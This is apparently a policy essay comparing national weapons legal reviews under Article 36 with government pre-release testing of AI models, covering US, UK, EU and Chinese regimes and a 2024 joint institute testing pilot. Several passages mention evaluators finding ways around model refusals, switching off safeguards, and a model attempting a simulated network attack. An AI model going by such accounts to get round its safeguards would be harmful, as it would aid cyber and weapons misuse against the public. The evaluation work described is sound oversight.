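While governments were drafting the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), and the protocol left reviews to each state. Later attempts to bring reviews closer together have relied on advice and voluntary exchange.

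The ICRC's 2006 guide was the first major attempt to bring national weapons reviews closer together. It followed a 2003 conference of governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, which set the goal of subjecting all new weapons to "rigorous and multidisciplinary review" (ICRC, *Weapons and international humanitarian law*, 2024). Besides its advice on timing and evidence, the guide suggests who should sit on a review body, which authority it should answer to and how it should reach decisions. A government that followed all of this advice would have a recognisable procedure, but it could still apply different treaties from other governments or accept weaker evidence.

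In 2016 the ICRC described the guide as "in the process of being updated" in consultation with states, and in September 2024 it was still describing a project to update it. The update would reflect current practice and identify the difficulties that new technologies create for reviewers. The ICRC was still consulting in April 2026, when it brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts to Kyiv to discuss how reviews can work when many groups develop and modify weapons, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from a research programme at Harvard Law School.

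States discussed their weapons reviews directly with each other at two meetings in the autumn of 2015. Britain hosted what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the first international Weapons Review Forum, where fourteen states discussed their procedures, partly among themselves and partly in open sessions with academics, procurement teams and arms companies. SIPRI held a smaller seminar in Stockholm with France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. It followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Such rules make officials more willing to talk, but they also prevent outsiders from learning which government follows which procedures.

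SIPRI's 2017 compendium went further because SIPRI asked governments for descriptions of their procedures that it could publish. Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted to let states demonstrate their commitment to the law, give international discussions of best practice a factual basis, and provide models for states that wanted to create or reform a procedure. The compendium clearly achieved the second aim, since it made a detailed comparison of nine countries possible. It is harder to know whether any government copied a procedure from it.

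None of these efforts asked states to adopt a single procedure. The ICRC wanted them to share how they conducted reviews, "not necessarily the outcomes". Some experienced practitioners opposed uniformity outright. According to Boulanin, Justin McClelland, who wrote about weapons reviews in 2003, argued that a uniform system would make it harder for each state to fit reviews into its own way of buying weapons. This is a reasonable objection to prescribing who sits on a committee or when it meets, but a weaker one to setting a common minimum of evidence, which a state could demand at whatever stage suited it.

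### The expert meetings and the Good Practices

The next attempts grew out of United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Some governments wanted a new treaty and suspected that others were promoting national reviews to avoid one. Even so, by 2023 the governments in the UN expert group had agreed that reviews should consider, among other things, a system's technical performance, its intended use and the types of target it might attack. They also agreed that exchanges of best practice "could enhance" reviews. Liivoja attributes the mild wording to worries about national security and commercial secrets.

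Australia's armed forces convened a meeting in Sydney in March 2023 to develop more specific advice. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the preparation in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The organisers started with every written submission states made to the UN talks between 2013 and 2023, and some from other participants such as the ICRC. Positions on legal reviews had barely developed over those ten years, but the submissions fell into six themes, including transparency, the independence of reviewers and the changes to a weapon that should trigger a new review. The organisers drew 18 discussion points from these, which the meeting's participants refined and expanded into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice".

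Participants at the Sydney meeting also concluded that better transparency and information-sharing were key to making reviews universal, according to *I, Killer Robot*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, published in The Strategist. A second Sydney meeting, in April 2024, brought together experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, according to *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). Government experts described how their countries reviewed autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and participants discussed definitions of key terms, the role of industry and information-sharing. The report still calls legal review "far from universal".

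The third meeting took place in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that governments again voluntarily presented their national practices on the first day. Participants also considered what the ICRC, academics and civil society groups were doing to support reviewers.

A separate group of six specialists has been turning this work into a document called *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. They are Damian Copeland, Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf. The group based it on submissions to the UN talks and on consultations with governments, companies, civil society and academics. It was still forthcoming when Goussac and Liivoja previewed it in the Lieber Institute's CyCon series in 2025.

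Two ideas in the preview would reduce differences between countries if governments adopted them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a finding that an AI system's normal or expected use is unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using it. Belgium's advisory reviews and New Zealand's binding ones would then have the same effect in the clearest cases. They also favour asking what a system does and whether international law regulates any of its functions, rather than whether it counts as a "weapon". Governments that define weapons differently could then still review the same targeting software. But this approach also brings in more areas of law, including human rights and space law, in which states have different obligations.

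### What has changed

The clearest changes are in national procedures. Besides the steps in Estonia, Finland and France, Liivoja reports that several states have updated their guidelines. Liivoja thinks the UN debate, which was happening at the same time, encouraged these changes, but acknowledges that it is hard to separate cause from correlation. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute gives more recent evidence in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), which summarises five regional consultations held in 2025. States told the organisers about progress since 2024, including good practices in legal review, though they were describing their own work, as in SIPRI's compendium.

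The largest documented gain in transparency, the Dutch archive, seems to have had mainly domestic causes. Boddens Hosang links it to a drive for openness in the defence ministry while parliament was preparing a law that makes government information public by default. The Netherlands had been urging other countries to share their experience since 2017, when its own opinions were still closed to the public. International encouragement may have helped, but changing national information law could do more for outside scrutiny than further expert meetings.

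The meetings have also had trouble reaching the governments that most need help. At least seven of the eight countries represented in Sydney in 2024 were already conducting reviews. Roughly 150 parties to the protocol have no known procedure, and there is little sign in the count that this number is falling. Regular contact may well improve the participants' reviews, and the organisers speak of a community of "like-minded" states. But the published accounts of the meetings include no test of whether participants now demand similar evidence or reach similar conclusions. The organisers could test this without revealing military secrets by giving several national teams the same fictional weapon and test file and comparing their answers.

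### Relying on another country's review

Governments could avoid some duplicated work by using each other's reviews. The nine governments in the compendium do this only to a limited extent, and Boulanin and Verbruggen mention no formal agreement among them to accept each other's conclusions.

Britain reviews a weapon even if another country has already reviewed it and put it into service. The UK Ministry of Defence's reason is that states' legal obligations and interpretations differ. That is a reason not to adopt another country's legal conclusion, however good its tests are. British reviewers list the documents they relied on, including trial results and computer models, in the footnotes of their advice. A foreign lawyer with access to that advice could see the evidence behind it without having to accept its conclusion.

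The United States applies a similar rule within its own defence department. Lawyers for the Army, Navy and Air Force often exchange reviews and ask each other to concur with their opinions. Yet Boulanin and Verbruggen report that if the Navy decides to buy a system the Army has already reviewed, it must still obtain its own review. A plausible reason is that the services may intend to use the system differently, and a review has to consider the intended use. Differing treaties cannot be the reason, because the services are subject to the same international law.

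New Zealand's reviewers must take account of other states' reviews and of how those states have used the weapon. Dutch reviewers can go further and accept a foreign government's legal assurance if that government is willing to substantiate its assessment, or if they have enough experience of its approach to international law and weapons reviews. They never accept a manufacturer's assurance. This stricter treatment makes sense because manufacturers want to sell the weapon, although a government that wants to export it may have a similar interest. Asking for the reasons behind an assessment protects against this better than relying on past experience. Even when the Dutch accept a foreign assessment, it only contributes to their own review. Boddens Hosang writes that each state must complete its own review, and that published reviews can help other states decide where to direct their research.

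Belgium's reviewers may rely on other states' test results. This is easier to justify than accepting another state's legal opinion, because a shell spreads its fragments in much the same way whoever fires it. Belgium's Royal Military Academy fires non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and models their impact, as part of an international effort to standardise how countries assess the risks of such weapons. The United States lets allied governments use some of its major test ranges.

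Shared testing could matter more as weapons become more autonomous. Boulanin argued in 2015 that testing autonomous weapons takes so much money and expertise that states have a strong incentive to cooperate. SIPRI added that no reliable method then existed for testing the most complex ones. States would have to agree on a method before they could make much use of each other's results, because a system tested in open desert may behave differently in a crowded town.

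Giacca said in 2016 that many states outside the small group with known procedures relied on information from manufacturers and on reviews conducted elsewhere. Without reviewers of their own, these governments would struggle to make the checks that the Dutch make before trusting a foreign assessment. The foreign review may also have applied different law from the law that binds them. For example, a government that has not joined the convention on cluster munitions might review such a weapon, approve it and offer it for export. Its test data on how many of the small bombs fail to explode could be useful to any buyer, but its legal approval would be no use to a buyer that has joined the convention, because the convention bans that buyer from using the weapon.

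## How AI reviews differ between countries, and how far they resemble weapons reviews

Governments that examine AI models before release work under very different laws. In China, a company must register a public chatbot before launching it. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but developers do not need its approval before release. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The United States also calls its programme voluntary, although it forced two models out of public use in June 2026.

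| | Legal power | Access before release | Main risks | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No licensing law, but export controls can stop a release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Cyber; also biological and chemical in unclassified tests | NSA director decides which models the programme covers | Assessments of Chinese models and draft guidance, but not the framework |
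| United Kingdom | None | By agreement with developers | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomy; weak safeguards | Developer | Selected findings and free testing software |
| European Union | Can demand information, test models, and restrict or withdraw them | Developer's own report, due by the time of release | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation | European Commission, through the AI Office | The rules, but little of the evidence |
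| China | Public services must pass an assessment and register | Provider's test results, plus official tests | Mainly unlawful or harmful content | Cyberspace Administration of China | The test standard and the names of registered services |

### The United States

American reviews follow two tracks, one unclassified and one classified. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, leads the unclassified work. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute's new name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with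 "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), but most of its publications still carry the old initials.

The classified track comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government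 choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period comes before a limited release to partners, though news reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". The order sets no waiting period before a public launch and contains no procedure for rejecting a model. A model that crosses the threshold enters the programme, but this does not mean it has failed a test. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

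The framework that officials wrote under the order seems to cover more risks but fewer kinds of model. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with a government briefing told the magazine that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. If Fortune's account is right, the programme leaves out models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This omission is odd, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards.

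Intelligence officials play a large part in these decisions. The NSA has a key role in the testing programme and wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A foreign institute can compare unclassified tests with CAISI, but CAISI does not decide which models the classified programme covers.

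### Whether the American programme is voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. It describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the whole public lost access. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

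OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners, on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licence, but that every developer saw what happened to Anthropic and will find the next request hard to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise calls the programme an involuntary approval regime.

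Not all of these critics object to government power over releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. It objects that a president acting in secret could favour one company or political party over another. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over Claude's military uses. It adds that Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

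The administration says it prefers cooperation. It announced an accord with the industry on 29 September, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI complied with the request over GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). There is also a legal argument against calling this licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not impose a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

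The courts may offer less protection than this argument suggests, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls it already had and did not need a new permit system. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, since the company delayed the release at the government's request. It is harder to judge from outside whether the same has happened with later models. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Other governments would struggle to align their reviews with such a policy, because they cannot predict what would lead Washington to act.

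### What the US government discloses

The White House went through the finished framework with leading developers in August but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about it, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

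The government first responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal, made in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, still stood in early November.

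CAISI's unclassified work is much more open. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model on a task, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). It also publishes detailed assessments of individual models. For example, NIST's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older.

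All the model assessments CAISI has published in 2026 are of Chinese products, judging by NIST's list of its output. The last joint pre-deployment test with Britain on that list dates from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Readers can therefore learn more about the US government's view of Chinese models than about its view of American ones.

Officials have good reason to keep the questions in a cyber benchmark secret, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or to the steps that follow when a model meets it.

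### The United Kingdom

AISI cannot compel access to models or impose decisions on companies or the government, so the developer decides whether to release a model. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has recent access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the spring, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that could test it. Within a week, AISI published a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

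The essay is full of praise for AISI, and its writer holds a policy fellowship funded by Google, one of the companies AISI tests. Its best example is still concrete. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. A reviewer without legal power can evidently change a product if the developer wants its help. But AISI depends on cooperation that the developer, or the developer's own government, can withdraw, as happened for 17 days in September.

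AISI publishes free testing software and some of its findings. It does not publish everything it tells developers, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers.

### The European Union

The EU has the widest formal powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under its 2024 AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

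A code of practice from July 2025 details the Act's requirements, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. By the time they release a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining what they tested and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

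Developers do not have to wait for an answer. The AI Office can ask for more documents, and if these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has these enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026.

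Before a model's release, the European review may consist of little more than receiving the developer's own report. The EU has stronger powers after release, but by then a demand to withdraw the model would affect people who already use it. The rules are public but the reports are largely confidential, and the code asks signatories to publish summaries only where this would help others assess or reduce systemic risks.

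### China

China's main rules date from August 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launch. The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Research and purely internal company use are exempt.

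A 2024 technical standard, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, set numerical requirements for the assessment. It listed 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of trade secrets, violations of privacy and content that incites subversion of state power. The provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks and test the service on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The provider also needed one set of questions that the service should refuse and another that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the service had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials also tested the service with their own questions.

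This is the most explicit pass mark in any of the four systems, but the scores are hard to compare even within China. Each provider writes its own questions, so a service that scores 93% may have been tested on easier questions than one that scores 91%. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their results.

The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes Chinese registration as a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. This description is accurate for public chatbots but less accurate for model weights that users abroad download and run themselves, because the rules apply to services offered in China. The Chinese tests also do not concentrate on the cyber and biological abilities that worry American and British reviewers.

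Some Chinese researchers want AI systems to be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends such tests, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This is much closer to AISI's practice than to China's registration rules. Two of the report's three leaders work in Beijing and the other at Cambridge, and it does not represent the Chinese government's position.

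### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

South Korea has the most binding rules of these four countries. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce the risks and submit the results to the science ministry. They do not need the ministry's approval to launch. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

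Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties and relies on cooperation, although the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The Japanese institute publishes guides to safety evaluation and red teaming. Singapore offers companies voluntary testing tools and guidance, which cover matters such as harmful content and data leaks. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, and the Canadian institute works mainly through research and joint tests with other countries.

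In all four countries, the developer normally decides whether to release a model, and the public sees more guidance than findings about named products. According to CEPA, AISI was the only foreign body with access to Claude Mythos in the spring. If so, none of the four countries' institutes had access.

### What AI reviews and weapons reviews have in common

Weapons reviewers and AI institutes both follow procedures that their own governments designed, but AI reviews vary even more than the nine weapons procedures that SIPRI compared in 2017. A Chinese company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot that fails its assessment, while AISI can review a closed model only if the developer agrees. None of the weapons reviews SIPRI compared depended on the manufacturer's permission.

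Secrecy makes both AI reviews and weapons reviews hard to compare. The US Defense Department keeps its legal opinions on weapons classified but described its review procedures to SIPRI for publication, while the White House has refused to publish even its procedure for reviewing AI. The Dutch archive of weapons opinions suggests that governments can disclose more than they expect. A similar archive for AI could start with the rules and final decisions, and keep the test questions secret.

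Reviewers in both fields also depend on the maker for information or access. The AI Office starts with the developer's report and the Chinese regulator with the provider's test results, much as most weapons reviewers start with a manufacturer's documents. British and American institutes run their own tests, so they rely less on the developer's data, but they still need the developer to give them access to the right version of the model.

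The Dutch rule against accepting a manufacturer's assurance that its weapon is lawful would suit AI reviews well. For example, the AI Office could use a developer's measurements without accepting the developer's claim that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Who uses the product

Weapons reviewers examine equipment that their own government wants and its soldiers will use. AI institutes mostly examine products that private companies will sell to the public, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of review in several ways.

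Weapons reviews and AI reviews differ in how conditions are enforced. If a Dutch commission finds a shell unlawful in towns, the minister can order troops not to fire it there. AISI cannot give orders to a company's customers, so the developer has to build any condition into the product, for example as a safeguard, or limit who can buy it. The preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners was a limit of this kind, and it resembles the conditional approvals common in weapons reviews.

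The effects of a poor AI review also spread much further than those of a poor weapons review. If Belgium approves a badly tested weapon, the weapon goes to Belgian forces, but if American reviewers miss a dangerous ability in a model, the developer can offer the model in many countries on the same day. Other governments therefore have a stronger interest in the quality of an American AI review than in the quality of a Belgian weapons review.

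They may also doubt the reviewer's independence. A defence ministry that wants a weapon has a reason to approve it, but its own soldiers will suffer if it fails. A government that reviews AI may want its national companies to succeed abroad. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI also promises to keep advocating for US interests. These commitments give foreign officials a reason to ask for the evidence behind a favourable finding, just as they should when a government reviews a weapon that it hopes to export. They don't show that CAISI's measurements are biased.

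Some AI reviews resemble weapons reviews in that the government is the customer. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of models during procurement. A government buyer can refuse a model or restrict how its staff use it, regardless of the law on public releases. If an army buys a model as part of a weapon, Article 36 itself applies.

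### No common legal question

Every Article 36 review has to answer the same question about international law. No treaty sets a common question for AI models.

Suppose a developer wants to offer one model in all four of the larger jurisdictions. The model is very good at breaking into computer networks, refuses most requests to do so, and discusses any political subject freely. In the United States, the NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model. The developer gives the government 30 days of access, releases the model to trusted partners and later launches it. In Britain, AISI finds several ways around the refusals, and the developer blocks them. In the EU, the developer sends the AI Office a report on cyber attacks and other risks, and launches without waiting for a reply. In China, the model fails the questions on political content, so the developer cannot launch it.

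Only China has stopped the model, and it did so for a reason that the other three reviews did not consider. The four authorities could agree on all the facts and still reach these different decisions. This evidence also does not show that the Chinese review is the most demanding, because it might have passed a model with the same hacking ability and more cautious political answers. In the earlier example of the acoustic device, by contrast, Belgium and Norway had to answer the same question about existing law.

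Article 36 gives states a common question, but their reviews can still differ because they have joined different treaties and the article sets no standard of evidence. The main benefit of the common question is that one government can criticise another's review in terms that both accept. A useful treaty on AI reviews would have to name at least some of the risks. If it merely required each government to review models before release, a Chinese test of political content and an American test of hacking would both satisfy it.

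### Several institutes can test the same model

Reviews of AI models are much easier to compare between countries than reviews of weapons, because several institutes can run the same model at the same time. Once a developer has published the model's weights, the institutes don't need the developer's permission.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot AI had launched the model as an online service on 16 July. The institutes released their assessment on 23 July, before Moonshot's planned deadline of 27 July for publishing the weights. They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight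 model in cyber tests. The most capable models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in an average of 20 tasks, but Kimi K3 never did.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes switched off the safeguards of the closed American models so that refusals would not lower their scores.

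The results are preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the choice of tests. The exercise produced one joint set of results, so it does not show whether AISI and CAISI would have agreed if each had worked alone. But it does show that two governments can examine the same product within days and publish the method and scores. Reviews of closed models still require the developer's cooperation, and the White House's request in September showed that a government can interfere with it.

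### Changes after the review

Weapons change after review too, but changes to AI models are more frequent and harder for outsiders to notice. A developer can train a model further or weaken a safeguard without renaming the product. Users can also connect an unchanged model to new tools that let it do things it could not do in the tests.

American officials ask for models that are nearly ready to launch, which reduces the risk that the public gets a different version from the one officials tested, but does not help with later updates. The EU code requires signatories to update their reports if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. In China, a provider must amend its algorithm filing within ten working days if the details change. Both rules depend on the company to notice and report the change.

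Buchan's test for weapons, under which a material change requires a new review, would work for AI if institutes agreed on which changes count. A new round of training probably should count, and so should removing a safeguard. It is harder to decide whether new tools should count, because they may come from other companies. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, so a later review can warn people about a danger but cannot remove it.

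### Which lessons carry over

The clearest lesson from Article 36 is that requiring countries to review weapons does not make their reviews similar. Later guidance and expert meetings have not produced a common standard of evidence, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from a general promise to review AI models. AI reviews will probably differ even more, because governments have not agreed on which risks reviewers should consider.

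If AI reviews follow the pattern of weapons reviews, they will spread slowly. The number of states known to review weapons has hardly changed in a decade, whereas CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having created AI institutes since the Network's launch in 2024.

New institutes do not necessarily conduct thorough reviews. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Germany's new AI security institute still faces open questions. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Weapons reviews have a similar weakness, since several governments have declared that they comply with Article 36 without showing how.

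The record of weapons reviews is least useful for judging how much two careful reviewers would disagree about the same product. AI institutes can measure this directly by testing the same model separately and comparing their scores.

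## Why institutes testing the same model get different scores

National institutes first compared their scores on the same model in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, and their technical staff met every week to discuss the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a pilot. The pilot is still the best public evidence of how much scores differ when each institute runs the test itself, because in the Network's two later exercises the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests.

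### The 2024 pilot

The institutes chose tests that had little to do with danger. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 is a set of questions about short passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage, so it can show whether a model makes up answers. Strong models already did well on both, but the institutes wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama. They also used a test covering 14 languages, which only the US institute ran.

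On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9% and the US score was 96.4%.

The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, which is how the software extracts the final answer from the model's text. The other was the limit on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. A model that correctly answers "42 apples" can be marked wrong if the software accepts only a bare number, or if the limit cuts off the response before the last line. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

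On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the results. They graded answers with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
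| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, refined for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

### Errors and choices

Singapore's first GSM8K score was too low because the model had solved some problems without getting credit for them and had run out of space while solving others. The institute corrected the score once it understood this. Nobody corrected the SQuAD2.0 scores, because using different prompts is not an error. The British score, from a basic prompt, is a better guide to what an ordinary user will see, and the American score, from a refined prompt, is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve.

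Debugging therefore brought the GSM8K scores together but would have left the SQuAD2.0 scores almost 10 points apart. To close that gap, the institutes would have to agree on a prompt, or at least on how much effort to put into one. The pilot's participants also tried reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies. For SQuAD2.0, the range would run from about 73 to 83, which is more informative than any of the three scores alone. But a range is less helpful to an official who has to decide whether the model exceeds a limit of 80.

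Some practices can be either errors or choices, depending on the circumstances. A token limit that cuts off many answers is an error if the institute wanted to know what the model can do, but it may be a sensible choice if real users will face the same limit. Prompt tuning would also be an error if the US team refined its instructions on the same questions it then scored. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the institute would change its own score after reading the transcripts.

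### Testing whether a gap is real

Laboratories that measure physical quantities have a standard way to decide whether two results agree. They calculate the normalized error, *E*ₙ, which compares the gap between the results with the uncertainty in both:

*E*ₙ = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is a margin, usually twice the standard error, that covers the true value about 95% of the time. The results agree if *E*ₙ is 1 or below. NIST's *Proficiency Test (PT) Supplemental Report* (2023), which explains how the agency compares weights-and-measures laboratories, also treats values between 0.7 and 1 as a possible reason to investigate.

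Suppose the margins in the pilot are expanded uncertainties. On SQuAD2.0, the British and American scores differ by 9.4 points and the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so *E*ₙ is 18.8 and the scores plainly disagree. On GSM8K, the British score was 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American score was 96.4 ± 0.5. The difference is 1.6 points and the combined uncertainty is about 0.78, so *E*ₙ is about 2.0 and the scores would still disagree after the debugging.

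However, the Network did not define its margins. Participants in laboratory comparisons usually report a standard error, according to *An outlier-resistant indicator of anomalies among inter-laboratory comparison data with associated uncertainty* (2018). If the institutes' margins are also standard errors, each must be doubled before it goes into the formula, which halves *E*ₙ.

| Comparison of UK and US scores | Gap in points | *E*ₙ if margins are expanded uncertainties | *E*ₙ if margins are standard errors |
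|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

The verdict on SQuAD2.0 stays the same, but the GSM8K result moves from clear disagreement to borderline. A value of 1.02 is technically a failure, but the institutes rounded their figures to one decimal place, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.2.

The margins are almost certainly standard errors. GSM8K's test set contains 1,319 problems, for which the earlier standard error formula gives 0.61 points at a score of 94.8% and 0.51 points at 96.4%, matching the published margins. Singapore gave no margins, but if they are calculated with the same formula, *E*ₙ for Singapore and the United States falls from about 3.3 before the debugging to about 0.1 after it. These two institutes used the same solved examples, so Britain's different examples may explain its slightly lower score, though the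 pilot did not test this.

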